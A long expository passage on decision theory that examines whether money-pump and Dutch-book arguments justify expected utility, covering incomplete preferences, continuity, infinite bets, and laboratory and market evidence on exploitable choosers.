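Economists can do without the wheel, but they then need another assumption in its place. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, replaces the wheel with bets that an agent makes with itself about how well its choices will turn out. He values a combination of these bets by multiplying the value of each bet by its stake and adding the results. His main condition, coherence, is that if one combination gives at least as much utility as another in every state of the world, it must be worth at least as much. He proves that, given the agent's utilities for outcomes, the agent satisfies coherence exactly when its choices fit expected utility, apart from an extra term that can arise when utilities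 have no limit.

The bettor who avoids unknown odds fails the test. Half of a ticket on each horse is worth $50 whichever horse wins, which is more than a certain $45. But adding up half the value she puts on each ticket gives only $40. She could reply that she would never value the two halves separately, since she can see that together they guarantee her $50. Cassese's condition therefore includes a version of the assumption that made the original Dutch book questionable, that a set of bets is worth the sum of its parts.

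### When money is worth more if one horse wins

The wheel may not measure an agent's beliefs, even if the agent satisfies all of Anscombe and Aumann's assumptions. Their theorem yields a single set of probabilities only if we suppose that the prize is worth the same to the agent whichever horse wins.

Suppose a trainer thinks that two horses have equal chances. If horse 1 wins, he will lose his job, and every dollar will be worth twice as much to him. If he pays x dollars for a $1 ticket on horse 1, he gains 1 − x dollars if horse 1 wins and loses x dollars if horse 2 wins. He breaks even in utility when

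0.5 × 2 × (1 − x) = 0.5 × 1 × x

so x is 2/3. He will pay about 67 cents for the ticket, exactly as he would if he gave horse 1 a two in three chance and valued dollars equally whichever horse won.

Comparing the ticket with a roulette wheel gives the same wrong probability. A $100 ticket on horse 1 pays only when money is worth more to the trainer, while the wheel can pay when either horse wins. If he values the ticket and a chance q of $100 on the wheel equally, then 0.5 × 2 = q × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1), so q is again 2/3. He ranks prizes in the same order whichever horse wins, and he doesn't care whether the wheel spins first or last. He obeys every assumption of the theorem, but it gives horse 1 a probability of 2/3 when he believes it is 1/2.

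Bets in something other than money do not settle the matter. Suppose the trainer also likes wine, and losing his job would not change how much he likes it. He would then bet wine at even odds but money at two to one. An observer could infer that the value of wine compared with money depends on which horse wins. But the same bets would equally fit a bettor who gives horse 1 a two in three chance and enjoys wine half as much if that horse wins.

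The trainer's response to news would not settle it either. Suppose he hears a report that was twice as likely to appear if horse 1 was going to win, and raises his probability for horse 1 from 1/2 to 2/3. Since money is still worth twice as much to him if horse 1 wins, he will now pay 80 cents for the ticket. A bettor who started with a probability of 2/3 and values money equally whichever horse wins raises it to 4/5, and also pays 80 cents. More generally, Nau finds that the ordinary rule for updating probabilities works on betting rates without identifying the bettor's "true" probabilities, so long as the news has no value to the bettor in itself.

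An observer could of course ask the trainer what he believes. But, as with Comet's owner, no bookmaker can punish him for the gap between his prices and his beliefs. In general, if an agent has probability pᵢ for horse i and an extra dollar is worth mᵢ to it when that horse wins, its price for a small $1 ticket on horse i is

pᵢmᵢ ÷ (p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ)

These prices always add up to one, so avoiding a sure loss does not determine how much of each price comes from belief and how much from the value of money.

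### Robert Nau's arbitrage approach

The decision theorist Robert Nau thinks we should accept this and base the theory on the prices themselves. In finance, these prices are called risk-neutral probabilities, because they are the probabilities the agent would seem to have if we assumed it did not mind risk. *De Finetti was Right* (Nau, 2001) contrasts de Finetti's betting rates with the hypothetical bets that later authors used to try to separate belief from value. Nau sides with de Finetti and argues that there is no numerical measure of pure belief.

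Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, builds theories of individual choice, games and markets on the single principle that people should not expose themselves to a certain loss to someone who observes their behaviour. Economists call the observer's opportunity arbitrage. For money, Nau sums it up as "don't throw it away or allow your pocket to be picked".

To test a set of bets, Nau lists what each one pays in every possible case. Suppose a bettor will accept two bets on a race between two horses:

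| | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Second bet | −50 cents | +50 cents |
| Both bets | −10 cents | −10 cents |

The first bet is worth taking only if horse 1's risk-neutral probability is at least 0.6, and the second only if that probability is at most 0.5. No probability meets both conditions, and the two bets together lose 10 cents whichever horse wins. If the second bet instead lost 35 cents on horse 1 and gained 65 cents on horse 2, any probability from 0.6 to 0.65 would justify both bets, and no combination of them would guarantee a loss. Nau's approach rests on a theorem that there are always either probabilities that justify all the bets or a combination of the bets that guarantees a loss, but never both.

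The same result applies to a market. If nobody can make a riskless profit, a single set of risk-neutral probabilities fits all the prices. Traders arrive at these probabilities by buying and selling until they would all bet at the same rates, even if their beliefs still differ. The trainer and the bettor who gives horse 1 a two-in-three chance disagree about the race, but they have no reason to trade small tickets with each other because both price them at 67 cents.

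Nau also objects to how Anscombe and Aumann's successors separate belief from value. They have to assume that a person could experience the same consequence in the same way whatever had happened. The trainer, for example, might have to imagine the comfort of a secure job when horse 1 has won and he has been sacked. Nau prefers to consider only amounts of money that people could receive in each case. In his announcement *New book* (2025), he admits that focusing on money limits where the theory applies.

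How far the principle supports expected utility depends on what else Nau assumes. In *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, Nau and McCardle (1991) wrote that where people can measure and exchange things in money, avoiding arbitrage is "synonymous with subjective expected utility maximization" in personal decisions. This is too strong if it means that avoiding a sure loss is enough, since bettors who avoid unknown odds can also avoid a sure loss by judging whole positions. In the 2025 book, Nau treats independence as a further axiom and uses risk-neutral probabilities to describe people who violate it. Their prices for small bets behave like probabilities at any moment, but may change with the bets they already hold in ways that expected utility does not allow.

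In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) also relaxes the assumption that an agent has a single price for everything, by removing completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms. A set of expected utilities then represents the agent's preferences. At least one member of the set combines a single probability distribution with a utility function that is the same whichever horse wins, but in other members the value of a prize can depend on the winner. Without completeness, the axioms no longer guarantee even the formal separation of belief from value that they gave the trainer.

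## Agents with missing preferences or absolute priorities

An agent that cannot rank every pair of options violates completeness, and an agent that gives one outcome absolute priority over others violates continuity. It is hardest to show that violating these two axioms leads to sure loss, and Omohundro's proof leaves both of them out. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) points out that the proof treats preferences without cycles as if they ranked every pair of options. For gambles with known probabilities, Omohundro offers a simpler variant of Green's argument, but Green assumed every axiom except independence.

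### Having no preference

In an example of Thornley's, someone can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, a small addition to either one would make her prefer it, as an extra dollar would if she were choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills. But she may still have no preference when $10 is added to the egg, although she would rather have the egg with the $10 than without it. Thornley says that she then has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, which means that neither egg ≿ album nor album ≿ egg.

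No utility function fits her preferences. If the album had the same utility as the egg alone, she would prefer the egg with $10 to the album. If it had the same utility as the egg with $10, she would prefer the album to the egg alone.

Preference gaps can also involve probabilities. *Money-Pump Arguments* cites Aumann's example of somebody choosing between a cup of cocoa and a lottery that gives either coffee or tea. He prefers the cocoa if the lottery will probably give him coffee, and the lottery if it will probably give him tea. A maximiser of expected utility would switch at one probability, but this person may have no preference between the two options across a range of probabilities.

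Gustafsson adds that gaps matter in practice only because small changes do not close them. If we replaced every indifference in a maximiser's preferences with a gap and changed nothing else, the agent would be no easier to exploit.

### Two swaps that lose $10

Suppose the woman owns the egg and $10, and a dealer offers her the album for both. She does not prefer the egg and $10 to the album, so she might accept. The dealer then offers to trade the egg back for the album, and she might accept that too. If she makes both trades, she has the egg again but has lost $10. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997.

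If the woman tosses a coin whenever she has no preference, she has a one-in-four chance of losing the $10. If the dealer keeps coming back, and the gap in her preferences doesn't depend on how much she has saved, she will eventually lose all her money.

But she could refuse either swap without giving up anything she prefers. The traveller with circular preferences, by contrast, paid because he preferred each option he took to the alternative. Gustafsson calls a pump like the dealer's "non-forcing" and agrees that it is an implausible way to exploit somebody. If she keeps the album, the dealer has merely exchanged it for an egg and $10.

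### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley proposes that an agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Once the woman has given up the egg and $10 for the album, she will not accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album. A resolute agent may have to refuse an option it prefers, but the woman does not, because she has no preference for the egg over the album.

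Thornley claims that this policy protects an agent from every possible money pump for completeness. He also claims that it never requires the agent to change its preferences or act against them, provided that

- its strict preferences are transitive,
- it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and
- it can predict its later choices and take them into account.

His proof considers an agent that can take A now, or wait and choose between B and C. Suppose it waits, and the policy then forbids B because B is worse than A. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken A at the start.

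To follow the policy, the woman needs to know the trades in advance. Suppose she gives up the egg and $10 for the album, which turns out to be a forgery. The dealer will exchange it only for the egg, without the $10. The forgery and the egg alone are both worse than what she turned down, so the policy forbids both of her remaining options. Thornley would blame her loss on her lack of knowledge rather than on her preferences.

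She can follow the policy and still miss a gain. Suppose she starts with only the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and $10. If she refuses the first swap, she has kept to the policy, because she has turned down only the album, which she does not rank above the egg, but she ends up with $10 less than she could have had.

### Comparing whole plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) deals with missed gains by having the agent compare whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans it still finds acceptable, discards any it previously ranked below another of them, and picks freely from the rest. The woman who starts with the egg alone would discard the plan of keeping it, because making both swaps gets her the egg and $10.

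Petersen assumes that the agent has precise probabilities, that it has finitely many plans, and that its preferences contain no circle in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one. This last condition is weaker than transitivity. What Petersen can prove then depends on how the agent plans:

| How the agent chooses | Where the result holds | Result |
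|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer by itself, without the new rule | Outcomes are certain | Its preferences never force it into a sure loss, but it may still suffer one |
| Picks an acceptable plan and reconsiders at every step | Outcomes are certain, or no event's probability depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards | It never follows a plan that it ranks below another available one |
| Predicts its later choices and plans around them | Outcomes are certain or uncertain, even if probabilities depend on its plans | It never follows a plan that it ranks below another one it could carry out |

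Petersen proves that an agent can still miss a gain if it plans around its later choices but discards inferior options using an ordinary rule instead of the new one.

These results show that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losing anything by following such a rule, but not that it will follow one, and the woman who tosses coins does not.

### Gustafsson's argument for ranking everything

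Gustafsson thinks that her preferences are irrational even though nothing forces her to accept the swaps. He again assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. He adds the principle that if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices must be irrational by itself. Nobody can make a whole series of choices at once, so a rule against the series that allowed every choice in it could not guide anyone.

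The woman who makes both swaps ends up with the egg she started with and $10 less. But she did not rank the album below the egg and $10, or the egg alone below the album, so neither swap seems irrational. Gustafsson concludes that her preferences must be irrational. To extend this argument to every gap, he also assumes that if a gap between two options remains after some small loss to one of them, it also remains after some small loss to the other.

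Rabinowicz offered a counterexample to the principle about series. In it, she is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts the album first, then the egg with $10, then the egg alone. The other puts the egg with $10 first, then the egg alone, then the album. The first swap is sensible by the first ranking and the second swap by the second, but making both is foolish by either. Gustafsson replies that the example assumes she does not look ahead. Even if she does, he says, the foolishness of the whole series never gives her a reason to stop at any particular moment.

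Thornley's policy does require her to stop at the second swap. Gustafsson considers the similar idea that she should assume her first choice was rational, which would require her to keep the album. Either way, her choice depends on an option she can no longer have, which violates Gustafsson's condition that an agent should compare only the outcomes it can still reach.

The same dispute arose over the agent that gives Allais's answers and keeps to its plan. Gustafsson's main complaint against that agent was that it refused a million dollars it wanted. The woman is in a stronger position because she has no preference between the album and the egg, so she needs some other way to decide. Remembering what she gave up is at least as good a way as tossing a coin, and it saves her $10. Gustafsson acknowledges that an extra requirement of this sort might block a non-forcing pump, but says further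 assumptions about the agent can close the loophole. Those assumptions may be reasonable in a theory of rationality, but they cannot show that an agent using the loophole will lose money.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they are in doubt if the argument for completeness fails. His argument against circular preferences is unaffected, because the three-offer pump uses only strict preferences.

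### Whether the gaps disappear in practice

John Wentworth raised a different objection in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He argued that Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences. For example, the woman who trades the egg and $10 for the album and then refuses to swap the album for the egg alone behaves exactly like somebody who likes the album best.

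Petersen replies that we should distinguish what the agent happens to choose from what its preferences require. If the woman faced the same options again, she might keep the egg and $10. Petersen gives the analogy of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we cannot conclude that it prefers hay. Wentworth answers that this only moves the change to the start of the plan, and that he cares about the preferences an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour.

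Each is partly right. The woman's behaviour fits some complete ranking over a single series of offers that she knows in advance, but it may not fit any complete ranking over separate series. She might choose the egg on Monday and the album on Tuesday, and adding $10 to either would not decide her choice. A maximiser who was indifferent between the egg and the album would always take whichever came with $10.

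But the more she remembers, the less separate the series are. Suppose she gives up the egg and $10 for the album, and the dealer's second offer comes as a surprise. Under her policy she must still keep the album, though she cannot compare it with the egg. Petersen accepts that surprises can close some gaps in this way, but proves a limit for cases without chance events. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank all the options within each group but none across groups. However many surprises there are, it can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups.

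This condition is demanding, because it fails if the woman can rank anything in one group against anything in another. If she prefers the album with a million dollars to the egg, for example, the guarantee no longer applies. It covers only missing preferences that no sum of money could settle. For other missing preferences, Petersen proves only that she remains free to choose among options that she cannot compare and does not rank below any other option.

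Bales is more interested in predicting behaviour than in how an agent really decides, and he suspects that a money-pump argument for completeness does succeed for that purpose. If Wentworth is right, the woman is not a counterexample to Omohundro, who claimed only that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility. But we could not work out in advance from her preferences which utilities she would appear to have.

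### Refusing every risk of one outcome

Continuity requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the sake of a better one. Many people take a tiny risk of death for £50, for example when they drive across town to collect a refund. But suppose a man prefers living with £100 to living with £50, and living with £50 to dying, yet would rather have £50 in safety than £100 with any risk of death, however small.

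Bales, adapting an argument of Gustafsson's, describes how a trader can use such preferences. Suppose the man has £100 and faces a 10 per cent risk of death, which the trader will remove for a penny. He prefers £99.99 in safety to £50 in safety, and £50 in safety to £100 with the risk, so he pays. He would also pay a penny to remove a risk of 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. He would even pay nearly £50 to remove any of these risks, because he prefers £50 in safety to every version of the gamble.

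The argument assumes that he would still prefer £100 to £50 if the £100 cost him a penny, just as *Money-Pump Arguments* assumed that the traveller would pay a little for a lease he preferred.

Bales calls the man "quasi-exploitable" because his payments do not guarantee a loss. If the risk is 0.01 per cent, then in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 he would have survived without paying and is a penny poorer, but in the remaining case paying saves his life.

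Paying a penny to remove a 0.01 per cent risk of death is worth it for anybody who values his life at more than £100. If the risk is one in a billion, it is worth it only for somebody who values his life at more than £10 million. A maximiser who puts any finite price on survival will keep the penny once the risk is small enough, whereas this man will pay it however small the risk is.

We can also show that no trader can force a sure loss on him. Suppose he ranks positions by their chance of death and uses expected money only to break ties. A position that is worse in every case has at least as high a chance of death and, if the chance is the same, less expected money. He therefore ranks it lower, so judging whole positions protects him, as it protected the agent with Quiggin's rank-dependent preferences.

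A trader who waits for news, as Green's outsider did, will not succeed either. The man's chance of death is the average of his chances after each possible announcement, weighted by how likely each announcement is. Anything that lowers his chance of death after an announcement therefore lowers it beforehand, and the same reasoning applies to expected money. His later choices therefore match his plan without his having to be resolute. He satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and he is safe from sure loss, but he does not maximise expected utility.

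He gets something he values for every penny he spends, so he is not vulnerable in Omohundro's sense. Other people might still think that he lives badly. Nearly everything a person does changes the risk of death slightly, so money would hardly ever affect his decisions, and he would spend almost all he had on removing smaller and smaller risks. People who say that safety comes before everything do not usually live like this, but that suggests only that they do not have his preferences, not that his preferences are irrational. Bales similarly doubts that a highly capable agent would necessarily avoid such payments.

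### Good bets that add up to a loss

Continuity limits how bad or good any one outcome can be, but it allows utilities that rise without limit across a series of outcomes. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Methuselah would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance, however small, of a longer life, if the extra life were long enough. For a one-in-a-million chance to be worth it, the extra years must have over a million times the utility of the dollar. Smaller chances require proportionally more utility, so his utilities have no upper limit. Yet his preferences seem coherent.

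McGee's infinite series of bets exploits a maximiser of this kind. Suppose a bettor values every dollar equally, and somebody will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. The first four bets are these:

| Bet | He loses | He wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if it first comes on toss 2 | 25 cents |
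| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if it first comes on toss 3 | 12.5 cents |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if it first comes on toss 4 | 6.25 cents |

The series continues this way forever. Every bet has a positive expected gain, so he takes them all. But whenever he wins one bet, he loses $1 more than he won on the next. If tails first comes on toss 2, for instance, he wins $9 and loses $10. If tails never comes, he loses $1 on the first bet, so he is certain to lose $1 overall.

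If he took only the first four bets, he would probably lose $1 but have a 1 in 16 chance of winning $45, and his average gain would be about $1.94. A fifth bet would turn the $45 win into a $1 loss and add a 1 in 32 chance of winning $93. Each further bet raises his average gain by moving the only win one toss later, so if the bets never end, he cannot win.

A lottery with an infinite expected value can cause the same trouble without infinitely many bets. In another puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues discuss, the value of each of two tickets is a power of two. If one ticket is worth $4, the other is worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, or about $4.57 on average. The same probabilities of double and half apply to every value except $1, when the other ticket is always worth $2. Two friends agree to share their winnings. One learns the first ticket's value and can pay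 a cent for a bet that adds the second ticket's value to their winnings and subtracts the first's. The other learns the second ticket's value and can pay a cent for the opposite bet. Whatever they learn, each expects to gain by paying. If both pay, the bets cancel out and the friends are two cents poorer.

Nobody could honour such tickets, because the prizes have no upper limit. If there were a largest prize, a friend who learned that their ticket was worth that much would refuse to swap, because the other ticket would be worth less.

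An upper limit on utility does not completely solve the problem. In a third puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden, which she wants above all to avoid. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the one in front of her, since a single piece never makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many. So she takes them all and is expelled. This can happen even if her utilities have an upper limit, since there is only one apple.

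### What these losses do to the argument

Arntzenius and colleagues do not think that Eve or the bettor has irrational preferences. If Eve had to decide about all the pieces at once, she should compare whole sets of pieces, and taking none is better than taking all. There is no best set, because she can always add another piece to a finite one. But they say that she is rationally required to take every piece if she decides one piece at a time, cannot bind herself to a plan, and is sure that no choice will affect the next. She then loses her place in the Garden because she cannot bind herself.

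Like Gustafsson, they hold that a series of choices cannot be irrational if nothing is wrong at any point. Gustafsson concludes that anyone who falls for a money pump must have irrational preferences, while they conclude that some rational people fall for money pumps. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* similarly finds that agents in such cases are vulnerable to a money pump although their preferences have no obvious defect.

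If this defence excuses Eve because she cannot bind herself, it seems also to excuse the agent with Allais's preferences who pays the trader to go away. That agent, too, pays only because it cannot bind itself to refuse his offer. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that the excuse has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. But if we reject it, we have to count Eve's loss against maximising expected utility.

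Defenders of Dutch-book arguments can instead set infinite cases aside, as Bales does when he considers only finite series of decisions. This is reasonable for Omohundro, who is concerned with resources that agents could really lose. It is harder to justify for Gustafsson, who holds that preferences are irrational if they force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation. He would have to explain why meeting a broker who knows all the traveller's preferences counts as such a situation but receiving Satan's offer does not.

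In finite cases, an agent who maximises expected utility is safe from sure loss if its expected utilities are all finite, it judges whole positions, and it updates its probabilities in the standard way. The man who refuses every risk of death is also safe in these cases, and so is the woman with the album if she knows the offers in advance and remembers what she turned down. An agent can therefore avoid a sure loss without maximising expected utility.

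## People and markets: do exploitable choosers lose money?

An agent with exploitable preferences loses money to a trader only if the trader exploits them. Experimenters have played that trader in laboratories, mostly against people who choose one option but name a higher price for another.

When people can have only one of two bets, many choose a safe bet with an 81 per cent chance of £4 over a long shot with a 19 per cent chance of £18, yet they put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this preference reversal. Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet, but will buy or sell the long shot at £4 and the safe bet at £3. A trader can sell her the long shot for £4, give her the safe bet in exchange for it, and then buy the safe bet from her for £3, leaving her with no bet and £1 less than she started with.

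### Pumping people in the laboratory

*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes an experiment in which Chu and Chu (1990) ran trades like these on real people. Anyone whose choices and prices disagreed was put through a cycle of trades that lost them money. They then repeated the same tasks, losing again each time their choices and prices disagreed, and quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided these losses when they moved on to new pairs of bets.

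Because the trades were compulsory, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would enter a money pump voluntarily. It does show that people change their answers when those answers lose them money within minutes. The loss may not be necessary, since Loomes and colleagues report that Cherry and Shogren got similar effects in 2007 by explaining money pumps with only hypothetical examples.

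People learned a fairly narrow lesson. In a 2003 experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, it carried over to imaginary gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, but people applied it mainly by lowering their prices for long shots. This fits the finding of Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, that reversals come mostly from overpricing long shots. People give the size of the prize more weight when they name a price than when they choose. Tversky and colleagues concluded that neither circular preferences nor violations of independence could adequately explain the pattern.

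So people learned from the money pump to make their prices agree with their choices. The prices and choices of an agent with Quiggin's rank-dependent preferences already agree, because both come from a single ranking, yet the agent can still give Allais's answers, which violate expected utility. Chu and Chu's subjects could therefore have become safe from these trades without moving closer to maximising expected utility.

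### Ordinary markets

Loomes and colleagues point out that most people rarely meet a money pump outside a confidence trick. They suspect that people protect themselves from tricksters by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, more than by having consistent preferences. They therefore tested whether trading in a market without a pump would also remove preference reversals.

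They divided 175 students into groups of five or seven, and each group bought and sold the two bets above in repeated auctions. The middle bid or offer set the price. After six rounds of each auction, the students chose between the two bets. The table shows how many of the 175 made a choice that conflicted with their first-round prices, and how many made one that conflicted with their sixth-round prices.

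| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
| Selling: chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | 10 | 19 |
| Buying: chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | 10 | 12 |

The total number of reversals did not fall. One likely reason is that only some mistakes hurt the bidder in an auction. Suppose a student bids £5 for a bet that she values at £3.50. If the price turns out to be £6, she doesn't buy, and if it is £3, she buys at a price she is happy with. She regrets her bid only if the price is between £3.50 and £5.

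Trading did not remove the inconsistency that Chu and Chu had exploited, but it did reduce the gap between what people ask for a bet and what they will pay for it. By the sixth round, the gap in market prices was no longer statistically significant. That gap does not expose anyone to a Dutch book, however, as the example of the bettor who quoted two prices showed.

Trading for a living does not always rid people of exploitable preferences either. Loomes and colleagues cite a 2002 study by John List, who found that professional sports-card dealers valued a larger set of cards less than a smaller one, a violation of dominance.

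### How much an exploiter could take

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum estimated how much money a trader could have taken from 494 American households, using supermarket records of their food spending between 1991 and 1993.

Suppose coffee costs $3 and tea $2 in January, and a household buys two packets of coffee and one of tea for $8. It could have bought one coffee and two teas for $7. In February the prices are swapped. The household now buys one coffee and two teas for $8, when it could have bought its January basket for $7. A trader could buy each basket in the month when it costs $7, sell it to the household in the month when it costs $8, and make $2 in total. The measure is that $2 as a share of the $16 the household spent, or 12.5 per cent.

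Of the 494 households, 396 made choices that conflicted in this way at least once, sometimes through a longer chain of baskets. The amount a trader could have taken was typically about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 in an average month. It was higher for poorer, older and less educated households. Echenique and colleagues could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained the conflicts, although their test tends to miss genuine conflicts.

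Nobody traded against these households, and Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character". But a household can waste money without a trader. The household in the example paid $16 for two baskets that it could have bought for $14 in the other order. By its own standards, it wasted $2 if it didn't mind which basket came first, but not if it wanted more tea in February.

### Choosing before and after the news

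The money pumps against Allais's preferences depend on what people do when they learn part of a gamble's result. Experimenters usually study this with the common ratio effect, a simpler relative of Allais's choices. People tend to prefer £8 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of £14, but a 20 per cent chance of £14 to a 25 per cent chance of £8. The second pair is the first with each chance divided by four, so an expected utility maximiser would make the same choice in both.

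Now suppose a person must first survive a risk that leaves her with nothing three times in four. If she survives, she can have either £8 or the 80 per cent chance of £14. Hammond makes two assumptions about decision trees. The first, timing independence, would require her to pick the same option whether she commits herself before the risk or waits until she has survived it. The second, separability, would require her to choose after surviving as if she had never faced that first risk.

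Anyone who shows the common ratio effect must break at least one of a small set of principles that includes these two. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four such principles with real money and found that people violated timing independence. *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* reports a further experiment, with three problems that differed only in when the uncertainty was resolved, and also finds evidence against the principle.

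This matters because the pumps need a person who breaks timing independence but respects separability. Machina's agent escapes them by breaking separability.

In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) tested separability directly. Each subject had one real decision, between £8 and an 80 per cent chance of £14. One group made it straight away. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, six of which would end the task with nothing. A third group first had to pick six of the eight squares, one after another, while avoiding a single losing square. The second and third groups each had a one in four chance of reaching the decision.

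If people reason as Machina suggests, survivors should be more willing to gamble than those who faced no risk. Survivors should be more cautious if they feel that they shouldn't push their luck, especially after six narrow escapes. The experiment found no evidence of either effect. Opposite reactions could have cancelled out within a group, but the result does not support the idea that people generally avoid the pump by considering past risks.

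These experiments suggest that the traders in the examples make roughly the right assumption about people, but they do not show that obeying independence would make people safe from exploitation. *When Allais meets Ulysses* (2014) reports an experiment in which more than a quarter of the subjects satisfied independence in simple gambles but violated two of the principles for choosing in stages. Their simple choices alone would have made them look like expected utility maximisers.

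People can also make inconsistent choices without being exploitable. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, formally define invulnerability to money pumps and add a requirement they call maximal opportunism. They prove that behaviour can meet both while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They need two further conditions to derive a consistent ranking that obeys the sure-thing principle. An experimenter who finds inconsistent choices therefore still has to check whether any series of trades would make the person lose money.

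### How competition can protect people

The trader in a money pump usually has no rivals. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, shows why this matters with a man who thinks that eating an apple will save his life. If many farms sell apples, the mistake costs him nothing extra, because he pays the same price as everybody else. But if he thinks that only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge him a fortune.

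Laibson applies the same idea to a woman whose preferences change over time. She has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Her utility from each day's food is the logarithm of the amount. Each day, she gives that day full weight and every later day half weight. So today she wants equal amounts on the second and third days, but tomorrow she will want twice as much on the second day as on the third. She does not foresee this change.

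| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On day 1, a trader without rivals offers her the more even split she wants and keeps about 0.17 units for himself. On day 2, he sells her back an uneven split and keeps another 0.16. She accepts both offers because each leaves her no worse off by her preferences at the time, but she ends up with less food on every day than she had at the start.

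If several traders compete for her business, competition will shrink their cut to nothing. She still changes her mind, but she ends up with what she had at the start. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this result. In their model of a competitive economy, consumers may have any beliefs about their own future behaviour and any time-separable preferences, meaning that what they consume on one day does not affect how much they value consumption on another. In equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives a different condition on preferences that also rules out such trades, without requiring time-separability.

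The example shows why the result holds. At market prices, the woman always swaps food for other food of equal value. As long as the relative prices of food on different days don't change, she finishes with food worth as much as she started with. She therefore can't end up with less food on every day, because that would be worth less.

### When competition is not enough

Exchanges usually involve transaction costs, even if no trader makes a profit. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), an earlier version of the paper, finds that Dutch books become plausible in markets with these costs, but only when people misjudge their own future behaviour. A woman who foresaw her change of mind would be safe even from the trader with no competitors.

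Even if she foresees everything, trading can harm her in another way. Suppose she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for the three days. In a competitive market she will end up with 3, 2 and 1. On each day she prefers what she started with, so she would have been better off if the market had been closed. She trades because she knows that tomorrow she would sell some of her food for the third day anyway, so she may as well eat more today. This is not a Dutch book, since she eats more on the first day.

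Hidden charges can also survive competition. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and half the customers each pay $80 in extra fees they didn't expect. Competition forces the bank to pass on this income, which averages $40 per customer, so it charges only $60 for the account. Unwary customers pay $140 in total. Careful customers pay $60 and avoid the fees with, say, $10 worth of effort. A rival with no hidden fees would have to charge everybody $100. If it warned the unwary customers about the fees, they would do better to stay with the first bank and avoid them, at a total cost of $70, so the rival gains nothing by warning them.

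Laibson cites evidence that companies do look for such customers. Ru and Schoar (2018) found that American credit card issuers sent less educated people offers with low introductory rates but higher late fees. But these people may lose money because they do not know what they will pay, rather than because their preferences are inconsistent. A maximiser of expected utility with the same false beliefs about fees could choose the same card.

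### The bird and the bumper

Laibson notes that economists have used Dutch books in two ways to argue that exploitable people don't matter much. One argument is that such people go bankrupt and drop out of the economy. The other is that we rarely see anyone ruined by a money pump, so exploitable preferences must be rare. Laibson and Yariv's theorem weakens both arguments, because people with unstable preferences can keep their money in a competitive market. The absence of Dutch books therefore does not show that everyone's preferences are standard.

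Omohundro has made a similar argument about evolution. An organism that behaves irrationally creates a niche for others to exploit, and natural selection then favours those of its kind that behave more rationally. The irrationality can persist if no exploiter has appeared yet. Evolution makes animals rational, he said in his Summit talk, but "only in the situations that actually occur". His example was a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's bumper for a month. If such birds had evolved among shiny cars, those that ignored bumpers would have left more offspring.

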